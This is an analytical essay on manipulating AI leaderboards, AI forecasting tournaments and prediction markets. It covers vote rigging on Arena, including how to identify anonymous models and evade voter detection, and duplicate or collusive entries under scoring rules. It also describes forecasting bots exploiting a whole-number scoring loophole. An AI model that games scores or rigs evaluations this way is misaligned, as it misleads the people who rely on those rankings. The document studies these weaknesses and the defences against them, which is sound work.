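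In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) tested how far copies of one model can raise another's rank, using a public set of about 100,000 Arena votes covering 55 models. For each model, they looked for the other model whose copies would help it most, then added as many as ten copies. One model rose from 19th place to 4th, though most gains were between one and seven places. Giving more weight to wins by strong models cut the largest gain from 15 places to 8, but the average gain rose slightly, from 2.74 places to 2.81. A simpler defence is to refuse to accept many similar models at once.

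### Rigging the votes

An attacker can also cast dishonest votes. Two teams simulated this on about 1.7 million past votes, without rigging the live leaderboard. The attacker must first work out which models are answering. In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025) did this by sending each model the same prompts many times and training a simple program on the words in its answers. With well-chosen prompts, the program recognised a target model more than 95 percent of the time. Arena discards votes when a model gives its name, but this method can identify a model without it.

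The attacker then votes for the target whenever it appears. Moving Claude 3.5 Sonnet from fifth place to fourth took 322 votes, and moving it to first took 3,127. The attacker had to start about 206,000 battles to cast those 3,127 votes, because most battles didn't include the target.

This attack requires more battles when the leaderboard has more models. With 129 models and random pairing, a given model appears in about 1.6 percent of battles. With 300 models, roughly the number on Arena now, it appears in 0.7 percent, and 3,127 votes would require about 469,000 battles.

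*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) describes a way around this protection. The Bradley–Terry model estimates all the models' strengths together, so a vote between two other models can also change the target's rank. For example, an attacker can vote against the target's closest rival whenever that rival appears. With 20,000 rigged votes, this approach raised the target by about ten places, compared with four when the attacker used only the target's own battles. The target still rose five or six places when it never appeared.

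A crowded leaderboard can even make rigging easier. Fleisig and colleagues found that the models easiest to move with rigged votes tended to be those just below a cluster of close rivals, where a few points can move a model up many places. The number of rigged votes an attacker needs grows roughly in proportion to the number of honest votes. Arena's text leaderboard now has more than 5 million votes.

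Huang and colleagues estimated that the attack would cost about $440 on a site with no defences, nearly all of it for training the program that recognises the target. They write the total cost as

cost = (N/m) × cost per account + N × cost per action + cost of the program

where N is the number of actions and m is the number each account may take before the site blocks it. Logins make accounts more expensive, and limits on each account's activity force the attacker to obtain more of them. Requiring a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep out bots, adds a cost to every action. Rejecting repeated prompts could add far more, since the attacker would have to train a new program for each prompt, at about $2.20 a time. For 206,000 battles that comes to about $453,000. The defence works less well against a model's owner, who can hide a recognisable pattern in its answers or keep a record of them.

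Looking for suspicious voters is less reliable. Min and colleagues found that an attacker who made about a fifth of the votes look normal cut the detection rate to 20 percent while losing less than 15 percent of the gain. Discarding votes that contradicted the models' past results reduced the gain from about ten places to six or seven. Arena told Huang and colleagues that it knew of no attempt to rig the leaderboard. It already had bot protection and limits on activity, and was adding logins and more bot checks.

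### The rules in 2026

Arena's policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, updated on 30 April 2026, still lets any company test several variants, see the results privately and withdraw a variant before testing ends. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every score and to cap the number of variants, for example at three per company, but the policy includes neither rule.

Arena now marks a privately tested model's score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive after release. Companies that offer a model on Arena before its public release must confirm in writing that the released version is identical to the tested one. Arena also publishes a list of retired models, which Singh and colleagues had requested after finding that Arena had stopped showing 205 of 243 models without announcing it.

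New votes shrink an advantage that came from luck. Suppose the highest-scoring of 27 equally good variants gained 13 points by luck over 3,000 votes. If Arena pools those votes with 2,000 new ones, the gain falls to about 8 points. At 27,000 votes in total, about as many as the leading model had in IT之家's summary of 7 September 2026, it falls to 1.4 points. That could still change a rank when two points cover four places, so discarding the test votes altogether would be safer. But new votes don't remove the advantage of choosing from 27 models that really differ in quality.

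Applying the same rules to everyone therefore doesn't give small submitters an equal chance, and a long list of models may contain few independent competitors. In the standings that IT之家 published on 16 November 2026, Anthropic had five of the top eight places, Google two and Meta one. All eight were separate models, and nothing suggests manipulation. But if an institution had taken the median of their answers to protect itself against any one company, most of those answers would have come from Anthropic.

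The institution could instead give each company one vote, however many models it enters. A company could still test many models and submit the best. The institution would also have to know who owns each model, which brings back the problem of certifying identities, because a company could otherwise gain extra votes by entering models through subsidiaries or friendly startups.

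## Forecasting tournaments: payment rules, duplicate entrants and coalitions

Metaculus, a website where people forecast public events, has run tournaments for AI forecasters since 2024 and now groups them under the name FutureEval. Each user may enter only one bot that competes for prizes, a rule that Chatbot Arena lacks. The bots answer questions such as how many vehicles Tesla will deliver worldwide in a quarter. The outcome of the event determines the correct answer, so an entrant gains nothing by studying the tastes of jurors or voters, although Metaculus has sole discretion over how each question resolves.

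### One bot per person

The main tournament runs three times a year. Each season has a $50,000 prize pool and 300 to 500 questions, according to the summer season announcement (Metaculus, 2026). Smaller rounds called MiniBench last two weeks and offer $1,000 for about 60 questions. Under the entry conditions in Metaculus' *Spring 2026 AI Forecasting Benchmark Series*, no human may take part in the forecasting, every forecast needs a comment explaining the bot's reasoning, and bot makers must let Metaculus staff inspect their code.

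Opening an extra account is easy. In the first season, Metaculus explained how to attach a second account to the same Google address by adding a plus sign and some text. Anyone caught entering twice forfeits all their entries. The main check applies only to winners, from whom Metaculus can demand proof of identity and tax forms when prizes are due. A person with ten winning accounts would therefore need nine other people willing to collect the money.

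A duplicate also costs almost nothing to run, because a second account can submit the same forecasts without paying for the models again. According to Metaculus' *AI Forecasting in 2026* (2026), the most successful bot makers in autumn 2025 spent about $1.40 per question on their models, or $420 over 300 questions. Copying a stranger's bot is harder, because Metaculus hides the bots' forecasts while a question is open. In spring 2026 each question stayed open for only 90 minutes.

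### The bots against ten professionals

Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* covers the January to April 2026 season, which had 173 bots and 297 scored questions. Metaculus ran 62 of the bots itself to compare models. For a match between bots and people, the organisers picked the ten bots that had scored highest on bot-only questions and combined their forecasts on 99 other questions, using the median for yes-or-no questions. They did the same for ten professional forecasters.

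For each question, the bot team's score was 100 times the logarithm of the ratio between the probability it gave to the actual outcome and the probability the professionals gave. The spring average was −1.25, which corresponds to giving the actual outcome 79 percent when the professionals gave it 80. The 95 percent confidence interval ran from −4.87 to 2.37, so the difference is too small to show that the professionals were better. As individuals, however, nine of the ten professionals beat every bot. In the second quarter of 2025, the team's score was −20.03, which corresponds to about 65 percent against 80.

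The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that, on a separate benchmark, AI has probably caught up with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records.

Combining bots into teams of two to ten raised the score against the professionals to around −2, from −4.51 for the top bot alone. Larger teams did worse, and the median forecast of all 173 bots was clearly less accurate than that of the top ten. The open contest was useful mainly because it gave the organisers many bots to choose from.

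Choosing by past accuracy also makes the combined forecast harder to bias. An attacker would need several bots good enough to qualify, whereas in a median of all 173 any account would count. However, the ten chosen bots may not be independent. Nine of the ten best-placed outside bot makers who answered a survey used GPT-5.4, so their bots may share its mistakes.

### Paying for honest probabilities

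A proper scoring rule is a payment formula under which forecasters expect to earn the most by reporting the probability they actually believe. The most obvious formula, which pays forecasters the probability they gave to whatever happened, isn't proper. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* shows this with a die. A forecaster who gives a six its true chance of about 17 percent earns 0.72 on average, one who says 5 percent earns 0.80, and one who rules out a six earns 0.83.

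The quadratic score solves this problem. It pays 1 − (y − x)², where y is the reported probability and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who believes the probability is p therefore expects to earn

1 − p(1 − y)² − (1 − p)y² = 1 − p(1 − p) − (y − p)²

Only (y − p)² depends on the report, and it is zero when the forecaster reports p. Someone who believes 0.8 and reports 0.9 loses 0.01 on average compared with reporting 0.8.

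Metaculus uses another proper rule, the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened. It then subtracts the average score of everyone else on the question and multiplies by 100. Metaculus calls the result a peer score, and the peer scores on any question add up to zero. Forecasters can't affect the average that is subtracted from their own score, so subtracting it doesn't change their best report.

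A proper rule can still reward something other than foresight if the organisers set up a question badly. Metaculus scores numerical forecasts by how densely a bot concentrates probability around the true answer. Some bot makers noticed that certain answers, such as the number of aircraft Airbus would deliver, had to be whole numbers. They put all their probability on whole numbers, in what Metaculus calls a "porcupine distribution". This raised their scores without improving their forecasts of deliveries. Human entrants, who had to draw their forecasts on a screen, couldn't easily do the same. Metaculus now converts such questions to a format that allows only whole numbers.

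Metaculus adds up each entrant's peer scores, sets negative totals to zero and divides the prize money in proportion to the squares of the totals. Sylvain's *Introducing Simpler, Fairer Tournament Scores* gives an example in which totals of 1,200, 600 and 300 earn $762, $190 and $48 of a $1,000 pool. Metaculus had considered paying in proportion to the totals, but found that this spread the money too thinly. Under the previous formula, the best forecaster took 41 percent of the pool on average. Sylvain calculated in *New Tournament Scoring* that squaring would reduce this to 21 percent.

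Squaring total scores gives forecasters a small reason to gamble, because the expected squared total equals the square of the expected total plus the variance. The confidence interval for the spring winner, GreeneiBot2, suggests that its peer scores had a standard deviation of about 32 points. For a bot with the same spread and an average of 10 points per question, variance contributes about 3 percent of the expected squared total over 300 questions, but 15 percent over 60. Metaculus accordingly describes its method as "essentially proper" for tournaments with enough independent questions. A bot that expects to finish near zero has the most to gain from gambling, since a negative total earns the same prize as a total of zero.

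Sempere and Lawsen criticised earlier Metaculus tournaments for giving forecasters reasons to distort their probabilities and withhold information. The squared formula weakens the incentive to distort probabilities but does little to discourage withholding information, because helping a rival still lowers the helper's own peer score.

### Why a single prize rewards exaggeration

The incentive to distort is much stronger when only the top scorer wins anything. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, give the example of two forecasters, one who believes an event has an 80 percent chance and another who believes it has a 90 percent chance. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which that forecaster expects one time in five. By reporting 95 percent instead, the first forecaster would win whenever the event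 happens, which they expect four times in five.

In 2007, Lichtendahl and Winkler modelled this kind of contest with two forecasters predicting one event. Each cares partly about their score and partly about a bonus for beating the other. Witkowski and colleagues report that forecasters who care about their rank typically want to state more extreme probabilities than they believe.

Real entrants do behave strategically. Andrew Landgraf won a 2017 contest on the data science platform Kaggle to predict the results of American college basketball games. He built one model of the games and another of what his competitors would probably submit, then searched for the entry most likely to finish in the top five, which won prizes.

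Adding competitors can make distortion more tempting. Witkowski and colleagues describe three forecasters who all know that a quantity is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If the closest forecast wins and all three honestly say 0.5, each has a one-in-three chance. A forecaster who says slightly less than 0.5 while the others stay at 0.5 wins almost half the time. With a hundred forecasters, saying slightly less still wins almost half the time, but each forecaster's chance when all are honest falls to 1 percent.

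An organiser who only wants the average forecast may not mind if competition distorts individual forecasts. Lichtendahl and colleagues showed in 2013 that, under one common model, the simple average of distorted forecasts is more accurate than the average of honest ones. In that model, forecasters share some information and also have some of their own. Honest forecasters all use the shared information, so their average gives it too much weight, and competing for rank leads forecasters to give it less. Witkowski and colleagues reply that better ways of combining forecasts beat simple averaging in practice and can make good use of honest reports.

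### A truthful lottery and what it costs

Witkowski and colleagues prove that a contest can't make honesty strictly the best policy if its winner follows automatically from the reports and outcomes. Their alternative is a lottery called ELF. With n forecasters, each one wins the prize with probability

1/n + (1/n) × (own score − average score of the others)

where the scores come from a proper rule and lie between 0 and 1. Everyone starts with an equal chance, which rises or falls with their relative accuracy. The probability of winning is itself a proper score, so the best way to raise it is to be honest. By their own reckoning, the forecaster who believes 80 percent in the example has a 50.5 percent chance of winning when honest and a 49.4 percent chance when saying 95.

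The drawback is that accuracy adds little to a forecaster's chance of winning. Among n entrants, even a perfect forecaster whose rivals are completely wrong has only a 2/n chance, or 1.2 percent in a field of 173 bots. Witkowski and colleagues also prove that, with two forecasters and one event, no smooth, truthful rule that treats entrants alike can do better without sometimes favouring the less accurate forecaster.

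With more questions, the organiser can hold a separate lottery for each and give the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. As the number of questions grows, the chance that the best forecaster wins the prize approaches 100 percent. This version gives forecasters an incentive to report truthfully only if the questions are independent and forecasters treat them that way. Questions about inflation in March and in April wouldn't be independent.

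The lottery also needs more questions as the number of forecasters grows. The original analysis required the number of questions to grow with the square of the number of forecasters. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (2021) proves that growth proportional to the number of forecasters is enough. Even so, Metaculus' spring season would have been too short. With 297 questions and 173 bots, each bot would have won the lottery 1.7 times on average, and the best bot could have expected at most 3.4 wins. About sixteen of the others would have won at least four times by luck alone.

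### Duplicates and deliberately bad entries

ELF removes the reason to exaggerate forecasts, but it also creates a strong reason to enter with many fake accounts, because every account starts with an equal chance of the prize. A bot that answers 50 percent to everything always earns a quadratic score of 0.75. If 20 honest entrants each average 0.9, each has a 5 percent chance of the prize. If one of them adds nine such bots, that entrant's ten accounts together have about a 31 percent chance.

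Metaculus' formula doesn't stop duplicates either. In Sylvain's example, five forecasters finish with totals of 1,200, 600, 300, −600 and −1,500. Assume they all answered every question. If the leader enters an identical second bot, each copy's total falls to 960, because each now competes against the other. But the totals of the second and third forecasters fall by a larger proportion, to 384 and 96, and the two copies together win $922, compared with $762 for one bot.

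Entering duplicates still pays in a large field. A bot entitled to 10 percent of the pool would get about 18 percent with one duplicate and more than half with nine. But dividing the questions between two accounts would lose money, because each account would earn about half the total score and so a quarter of the prize that a single account would win.

A deliberately bad bot can also help its owner. Suppose the forecaster in third place adds a bot that does a little worse than the last-placed entrant. The bot lowers the average against which Metaculus measures everyone else, so the three prize winners' totals rise by between 240 and 276 points. That matters most to those with small totals, and the third-placed forecaster's prize rises from $48 to $105. The bad bot wins nothing, so its owner never has to prove who they are. More competitors do weaken this tactic. In a field of 173, a bot that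 scores 100 points below average on every question raises everyone else's score by only about 0.6 points per question.

Stakes offer a way to make duplicates pointless. In the weighted-score wagering mechanism, which Lambert and colleagues introduced in 2008, each player bets an amount w on a forecast. A player whose forecast earns a score s between 0 and 1 receives

w × (1 + s − s̄)

where s̄ is the average score of all players, weighted by their stakes. Players who beat the average gain at the expense of those who fall below it, and nobody can lose more than their stake. Now let a player divide the stake into a and b and place both on the same forecast:

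a + b = w, and both parts score s, so s̄ stays the same.
a(1 + s − s̄) + b(1 + s − s̄) = w(1 + s − s̄).

A player who splits a stake between two accounts with the same forecast receives the same total as with one account, so the mechanism is Sybil-proof. Giving the accounts different forecasts doesn't help on average, because the scoring rule is proper and any forecast that differs from the player's belief has a lower expected score. If one account deliberately submits a bad forecast, the money it loses is shared among all the other accounts in proportion to their stakes, so the player recovers only part of it.

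The drawback of this protection is that the payouts add up to the stakes, with no outside prize money, so anyone who expects to be less accurate than average should stay out. Many of the students and hobbyists who enter Metaculus' tournaments for free might stay out if they had to put up a stake.

It also lets a player profit without knowing anything about the event. Suppose one player stakes $100 on a probability of 0.2 and another stakes $100 on 0.8. Whether or not the event happens, one scores 0.96 and the other 0.36. A third player who stakes $100 on 0.5 is certain to score 0.75. The average score is then 0.69, so the third player receives $106. If ten players copy this strategy, each gains only $1.50, but together they take $15 from the two players who brought the information. Competition among the copiers therefore increases the losses of the players the organiser most wants to attract.

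The copiers need to know or guess the other forecasts, which is one more reason to hide them. Chen and colleagues proposed a different remedy in *Removing Arbitrage from Wagering Mechanisms* (2014). They compare each player's score with the score of the other players' combined forecast, so a copier who repeats the combined forecast can't outscore it.

### Certain profits from collusion

The copier profits because, under the quadratic score, a compromise between differing forecasts always scores more than those forecasts do on average. Forecasters can also use this together. Suppose an organiser pays two people their quadratic scores, and they believe the probability of an event is 0.2 and 0.8 respectively. If both report honestly, one earns 0.36 and the other 0.96, a total of 1.32 whether or not the event happens. If both report 0.5, each earns 0.75 either way, for a total of 1.50. They can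 agree beforehand to share the extra 0.18 so that both are certain to gain.

The same calculation works for a group of any size. If its members believe p₁, p₂ and so on, with an average of p̄, reporting p̄ together earns them an extra

(p₁ − p̄)² + (p₂ − p̄)² + …

whatever happens. A hundred forecasters, half at 0.2 and half at 0.8, would gain 9 in total, fifty times as much as the pair. The gain per member is the same, though.

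Bots in a Metaculus tournament could do this too. If two bots have true estimates of 20 and 80 percent but both submit 50, their combined peer score in a field of 173 rises by about 44 points on that question. The spring winner averaged 19. Bots with estimates of 45 and 55 percent would gain only about one point between them, so bots built on similar models usually have little to gain. Bot makers who pool their evidence and both come to believe 50 percent are forecasting honestly, although their scores look the same as those of bots that misreport.

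If the organiser only wants the simple average, this collusion does no harm, because the average is 0.5 either way. But the organiser can no longer see that the forecasters disagreed, which might have been a reason to ask more people, or learn which of them to trust next time. If past results justified giving the 0.8 forecaster three times as much weight as the other, the right answer would have been 0.65. The colluders are also guaranteed a profit from any shared report between about 0.42 and 0.58, not just the exact average, so the organiser can't infer their beliefs from what they report.

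### The search for a rule that colluders cannot beat

Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *Strictly Proper Contract Functions Can Be Arbitrage-Free*, trace this observation to a 1983 survey by French. Chun and Shachter generalised it in 2011 and called the certain profit "arbitrage". They assumed that the organiser pays each forecaster separately under the same strictly proper rule, meaning one where a forecaster's only best report is the honest one. Under any such rule, every group whose members don't all agree can profit. Chun and Shachter also asked whether a payment scheme could prevent arbitrage by making each forecaster's payment depend on the others' reports as well, and thought it unlikely.

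*Preventing Arbitrage from Collusion When Eliciting Probabilities* (Freeman et al., 2020) gives a partial solution that works if forecasts must stay at least ε away from 0 and 1. The payments it needs grow exponentially with 1/ε, so lowering the limit from 10 percent to 1 percent multiplies the exponent by ten. Metaculus allows probabilities as low as 0.1 percent on yes-or-no questions. Scaling the payments down doesn't help, because forecasters would then earn almost nothing for accuracy across most of the range.

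With two forecasters, the organiser can make collusion unprofitable for the pair by paying each one their own score minus the other's, so that the two payments always sum to zero. With three or more, the organiser can still make all the payments sum to zero, but two forecasters can collude at the expense of the rest.

The weakness of the weighted-score mechanism is that forecasters can profit by colluding. If the forecasters at 0.2 and 0.8 stake $100 each and both switch to 0.5, together they gain $6 when one honest outsider stakes the same amount. They gain about $16 with 18 honest outsiders, and almost $18 in a very large field. Additional honest competitors make this collusion more profitable because the colluders can take money from more people.

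Neyman and Roughgarden solved the problem for any number of forecasters and for reports anywhere from 0 to 1. With m forecasters, each one receives

own score − (m − 1)² × score of the others' average forecast + α × probability the others gave, on average, to what happened

where the scores are quadratic and α is a constant. Only the forecaster's own score depends on their report, so honesty remains the best policy for anyone acting alone.

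Collusion fails because it raises the members' penalties as well as their scores. If a third forecaster reports 0.5 and we ignore α for the moment, the other two still raise their own scores by 0.18 in total when they move from 0.2 and 0.8 to 0.5. But each member's new report also improves the average forecast used to penalise the other, so the two penalties rise by 0.18 in total as well. The factor of (m − 1)² makes this cancellation exact for coalitions of every size, because one forecaster's report has only a 1/(m − 1) share in the others' average and the quadratic score squares that share.

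A coalition's total payment therefore depends only on the average of its members' reports. Members can still change that average, but they can't guarantee a profit by doing so. If the two colluders both move to 0.6, they gain 0.20 when the event doesn't happen and lose 0.20 when it does. A small negative α closes one remaining loophole that exists when everyone outside a pair assigns some outcome zero probability.

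### What the contract leaves open

This definition of arbitrage covers only schemes in which the coalition can't lose. Colluders willing to take a risk can still do better on average than honest forecasters. Suppose the organiser shifts and scales the payments so that each lies between $0 and $1,000, and three forecasters all think an event is a coin toss. If they say so, each receives $350. If all three say the event is certain, each receives $200 when it happens and $800 when it doesn't, an average of $500. The organiser gets a confident forecast that none of the forecasters believes, which is arguably worse than the hidden compromise that the contract prevents. Neyman and Roughgarden point out this weakness and leave open whether any strictly proper rule avoids it.

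Large fields also weaken the reward for accuracy, because the penalty grows with the square of the number of other forecasters. With three forecasters and payments between $0 and $1,000, a forecaster earns $200 more for the best possible forecast than for the worst. With ten forecasters the difference is about $12, and with 173 it is about three cents, which few people would build a bot to earn. The organiser could raise the payments, but the total budget would have to grow very quickly as the field grew.

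The contract also doesn't prevent duplicate entries. If one of the three coin-toss forecasters opens a second account and the organiser applies the rule to four entrants, each account receives $300. That forecaster collects $600, up from $350, without lying about the event or taking any risk. Neyman and Roughgarden's result compares different reports from a fixed set of forecasters, so it doesn't cover someone who adds a forecaster to the set.

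A payment rule for forecasters can protect against duplicate accounts without protecting against coalitions, or the reverse, so an organiser who has secured one protection still has to check for the other. The weighted-score mechanism pays nothing extra for a second account but lets a coalition guarantee itself a profit. Neyman and Roughgarden's contract prevents that guaranteed profit but can pay extra for a second account. By contrast, Yaish and colleagues show that an inequality measure immune to people splitting their wealth between accounts must also be immune to people pooling it.

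## Prediction markets: how long a manipulated price lasts

An attacker can move a market price without fake identities by spending enough money, because the price depends on the money traded, not the number of accounts. Robin Hanson and several co-authors argue that this attack tends to defeat itself, because an attacker who pays to make a price wrong gives others a chance to profit by correcting it.

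### The manipulator as a subsidy

Hanson's blog post *Rah Price Manipulators* replies to the journalist Matt Yglesias, who worried that coal and oil companies would willingly lose money in a market on climate change if a misleading price helped defeat clean-energy laws. Hanson answered that such companies would make the price more accurate. Their trades contain no information, so on average they lose money to better-informed traders. When traders expect manipulators, research pays better, so more people do it. Hanson called this a reasonable presumption, not a guarantee.

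Hanson and Oprea (2009), in *A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy*, put the argument into a model based on Albert Kyle's 1985 model. The manipulator wants the price near a target that the other traders don't know. Those traders allow for the push they expect, so the manipulator's average target has no effect on the price. The unpredictable part of the push works like random trading and makes informed trading more profitable.

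How much this helps depends on who responds. In the simplest version of Kyle's model, if N traders know what a contract is worth, the price leaves 1/(N + 1) of the uncertainty (measured as variance) unresolved, however much random trading there is. Each informed trader earns a profit proportional to

size of the random trading / (√N × (N + 1))

Suppose one informed trader only just covers the cost of research. Random trading must grow to about 2.1 times its original size before a second informed trader can cover that cost too. The unresolved share then falls from a half to a third. If nobody else joins, the manipulator's trades don't make the price more accurate, and the informed trader has to bet more just to keep it as accurate as before.

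Hanson also distinguishes this average effect from the effect of a single trade. A manipulator's purchase raises the price as long as other traders think the buyer may know something. An institution that relies on one price may therefore get a wrong answer, even if manipulators improve prices on average.

### Manipulators in the laboratory

Hanson, Oprea and David Porter tested the idea in an experiment published in 2006, which Deck, Lin and Porter (2011) describe in *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets*. Volunteers traded an asset that would pay one of three amounts. The experimenters told half the traders one of the two wrong amounts and told the other half the second, so together the traders had enough information to work out the right one. In some sessions, the experimenters also gave some traders a bonus that rose with the median price. The remaining traders knew which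 way the bonus holders wanted to push the price and allowed for it, which made the manipulation ineffective.

In *Can Manipulators Mislead Prediction Market Observers?*, Oprea, Porter and colleagues added observers who could see the prices but couldn't trade. Manipulators earned more when more observers guessed the answer the manipulators wanted. The manipulators tried to move prices, but Deck and colleagues report that this did not make the observers' forecasts less accurate.

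Deck and colleagues suspected that these manipulators had too little reason to persist. They bore their own trading losses, and each would have preferred that the others lose money moving the price. In the new experiment, eight traders each received 300 units of money and a hint, with a two-thirds chance of being right, about whether an asset was worth 0 or 100. A trader who saw only one hint, in favour of 100, should value the asset at 67. Someone who saw all eight hints, with six in favour of 100, should value it at 94.

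The manipulators knew the true value, had plenty of money and earned their pay only when outside forecasters invested in the wrong answer. They stopped the market from pooling information and misled the forecasters. Any money they lost by trading went to the other traders, which is the subsidy Hanson describes, but here it didn't correct the price. The design deliberately favoured the manipulators, and the researchers ran only one session of each version. Unaccepted offers to buy and sell remained informative despite the manipulation, so an institution would do well to look at those as well as at completed trades.

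### Random shocks to 817 markets

Laboratory traders have only one market to watch. In *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, Rasooly and Rozzi (2025) instead ran their experiment on Manifold, a site where about 10,000 active users bet a play currency called mana on elections, wars, AI and many other topics. At the time, users could turn 100 mana into a $1 donation to charity.

Between December 2023 and April 2024, Rasooly and Rozzi randomly assigned 817 markets to three groups. In one group they bought "yes" shares until the price rose by five percentage points, in another they bought "no" shares until it fell by five, and in the third they did nothing. They recorded prices every hour for 30 days and again after 60 days. Their trades carried no information, so if other traders had fully reversed the price changes, the "yes" and "no" groups would have ended up with the same average price.

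| Time since the trade | Gap between "yes" and "no" groups | Share of the push undone |
|---|---|---|
| At once | 10 points | 0% |
| 7 days | 7.5 points | 25% |
| 30 days | 6.9 points | 31% |
| 60 days | 5.6 points | 44% |

The last row includes 46 markets that had already settled, where a push could no longer affect the price. In the other 771, the gap was 5.9 points.

Busier markets recovered faster. In markets with at least the median number of traders, other traders undid 33 percent of the push within a week, compared with 17 percent in markets with fewer traders. When the markets were split by total trading volume instead, the figures were 31 and 19 percent. Where the question also appeared on Metaculus, which gave traders an outside estimate, they undid 47 percent, compared with 23 percent in the other markets. But even in the quarter of markets with the most traders, which averaged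 56 each, only 37 percent of the push disappeared within a week.

These comparisons are weaker than the main result. Only the one for trading in the previous 24 hours is significant at the usual 5 percent level, and the difference by total volume could easily be chance. Rasooly and Rozzi also couldn't assign these traits at random, so busy markets may resist manipulation for some other reason, such as having clearer questions.

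Their model explains why a correction can stop halfway. Traders have limited money and dislike risk, so they stop betting before the price has fully returned. In a simulated market of eleven traders, they undid only about 40 percent of a five-point push. Traders may also learn from the price itself:

new belief = λ × price + (1 − λ) × old belief

A trader who thought an event had a 50 percent chance and then sees a price of 55 will move to 52 if λ, the weight the trader gives the price, is 0.4. That trader now bets against an error of three points instead of five. If λ is 1 for everyone, nobody bets against the manipulated price and it never recovers. An outside forecast gives traders something besides the price to rely on, which would explain why prices recovered faster on questions that were also on Metaculus.

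### What a correction pays

Manifold's pricing formula lets us calculate the subsidy. An automated dealer holds "yes" and "no" shares and keeps the product of the two quantities constant. The price of "yes" is the number of "no" shares divided by the total. If the dealer starts with 1,000 of each, as in Rasooly and Rozzi's simulation, a manipulator who moves the price from 50 to 55 percent pays about 105.5 mana for 201 "yes" shares. If the event's true probability is 50 percent, those shares are worth 100.5 mana. The manipulator therefore loses about 5 mana on average, which goes to a trader who moves the price back to 50 percent.

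Five mana was worth five cents when donated to charity. Rasooly and Rozzi also left out any market where the push would have cost more than 200 mana, and at that limit the reward for correcting a price of this kind is about ten cents. Their result is compatible with Hanson's argument that people correct errors when it pays them to. Traders in the 2006 experiment were at their screens and knew that manipulators were among them, whereas on Manifold someone had to notice a plausible-looking price, know it was wrong and act for a few cents. The subsidy only works if informed traders with money are watching that market.

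Rasooly and Rozzi later repeated the experiment on 110 Manifold markets that used a currency redeemable for dollars. Pushing each price by four points cost them $15.72 on average, which by the same formula leaves about 60 cents for whoever corrects the price. The gap shrank substantially over six days but did not close. Switching to real money made little difference by itself. Among markets with recent trading, other traders undid 43 percent of the push, compared with 51 percent in similar play-money markets.

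Manipulated prices may not recover any faster in much larger markets. Rasooly and Rozzi suspect that a five-point push might last longer there, because it costs more to undo and looks more like the work of someone with inside knowledge. But Rhode and Strumpf, quoted by Deck and colleagues, studied past speculative attacks on political betting markets and found that prices nearly always returned quickly to about their previous levels. However, nobody can observe what those prices would have been without the attacks, a problem that random assignment solves. In a market as thinly traded as Deep Funding's, an organiser shouldn't assume that anyone is watching for manipulated prices.

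### Whether bots supply the attention

Software can monitor thousands of small markets continuously. Rasooly and Rozzi report that bots looking for mispriced markets already did a large portion of the trading on Manifold during the experiment, but the effects of the manipulation on prices still lasted for two months.

Those bots were primitive by current standards. Dan Schwarz, who runs the forecasting company FutureSearch, writes in Asterisk (2026) that the company entered AI forecasters in a play-money market in January 2024. The forecasters ran on GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 2, which are now very weak models, but still outperformed most human traders.

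A better forecaster still has to cover its costs. On Manifold's formula, correcting a price that a manipulator pushed five points from 50 percent earns about 4.8 percent of what the manipulator spent. Metaculus' most successful bot makers spent $1.40 per question, so a bot with the same costs breaks even only if the manipulator spent at least $29. If the bot has to check twenty markets to find one manipulated price, that figure rises to about $590. A cheap program that flags sudden price changes would reduce the number of full checks.

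Extra bots don't solve this problem because, as in Deep Funding's market, the first to correct the price takes the profit. If ten equally fast bots check the same market, each can expect only a tenth of the profit. Competition speeds up profitable corrections but gives nobody a reason to make unprofitable ones. An institution that wants someone to watch a small market may have to pay them.

Bots could even prolong an error. A bot that searches the web for forecasts may find the manipulated price and treat it as evidence, which amounts to a higher λ in Rasooly and Rozzi's model. An experiment that set language-model traders against a manipulator could measure this effect, but trading records can't because they don't show how a trader reached a decision.

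A few accounts dominate the large real-money markets. According to *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026), people with more than 5,000 trades make up 0.2 percent of users in election markets on the exchange Kalshi but account for 78.7 percent of the volume. The paper infers that anyone who trades this often is watching continuously or using an algorithm. These frequent traders earned 1.5 percent on the money they traded, while people who traded only once lost 56 percent. *Polymarket-v1 Database* (2026) reports a similar concentration on Polymarket, Kalshi's main rival. Among addresses that post offers for others to accept, the top 1 percent account for 84.1 percent of that side of the trading. One person can own several addresses, so even fewer people may be involved. A market with thousands of participants may therefore depend on a handful of them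 to correct its price.

These traders go to the markets with the most money. Schwarz estimates that sports make up about 90 percent of Kalshi's volume, and that sports, cryptocurrency prices and elections together make up over 80 percent of Polymarket's. Kalshi's weekly COVID-19 markets in 2021 averaged only $8,000 in volume. The price in one implied a 3 percent chance of a rise in German cases that occurred about a week later with the Omicron variant. Schwarz also found that more trading went with greater accuracy only in markets that lasted at least 90 days, about a quarter of the sample.

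Exchanges also use AI to look for manipulators. Asaf Meir, the head of Solidus Labs, which sells surveillance software to exchanges, told a congressional subcommittee that human analysts check every alert the software raises (*Written Testimony of Asaf Meir*, 2026). At one exchange they handled over 121,000 alerts in three months. Meir warned that on platforms where traders use pseudonyms, one person can trade through many accounts, and software that checks each account separately may miss the pattern.

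### Corrupting the answer

An attacker who can change the answer a market settles on avoids the usual loss from trading at a false price and may profit.

*Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026) examines 16,073 Polymarket contracts on the price of bitcoin, traded between February and April 2026. Each paid $1 if bitcoin ended a five-minute period at or above its starting price. Someone who held "up" contracts could buy enough bitcoin in the final seconds to raise its price to at least that level, then sell it again.

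The researchers looked for such purchases on Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange. After Polymarket launched the contract, the imbalance between buying and selling in the last ten seconds rose by about 50 percent. The increase was nearly four times as large when the contract was still close to even odds, where a small push matters most. In those cases about a quarter of the price movement reversed within the next ten seconds, whereas a price that had moved because of real news would have stayed where it was.

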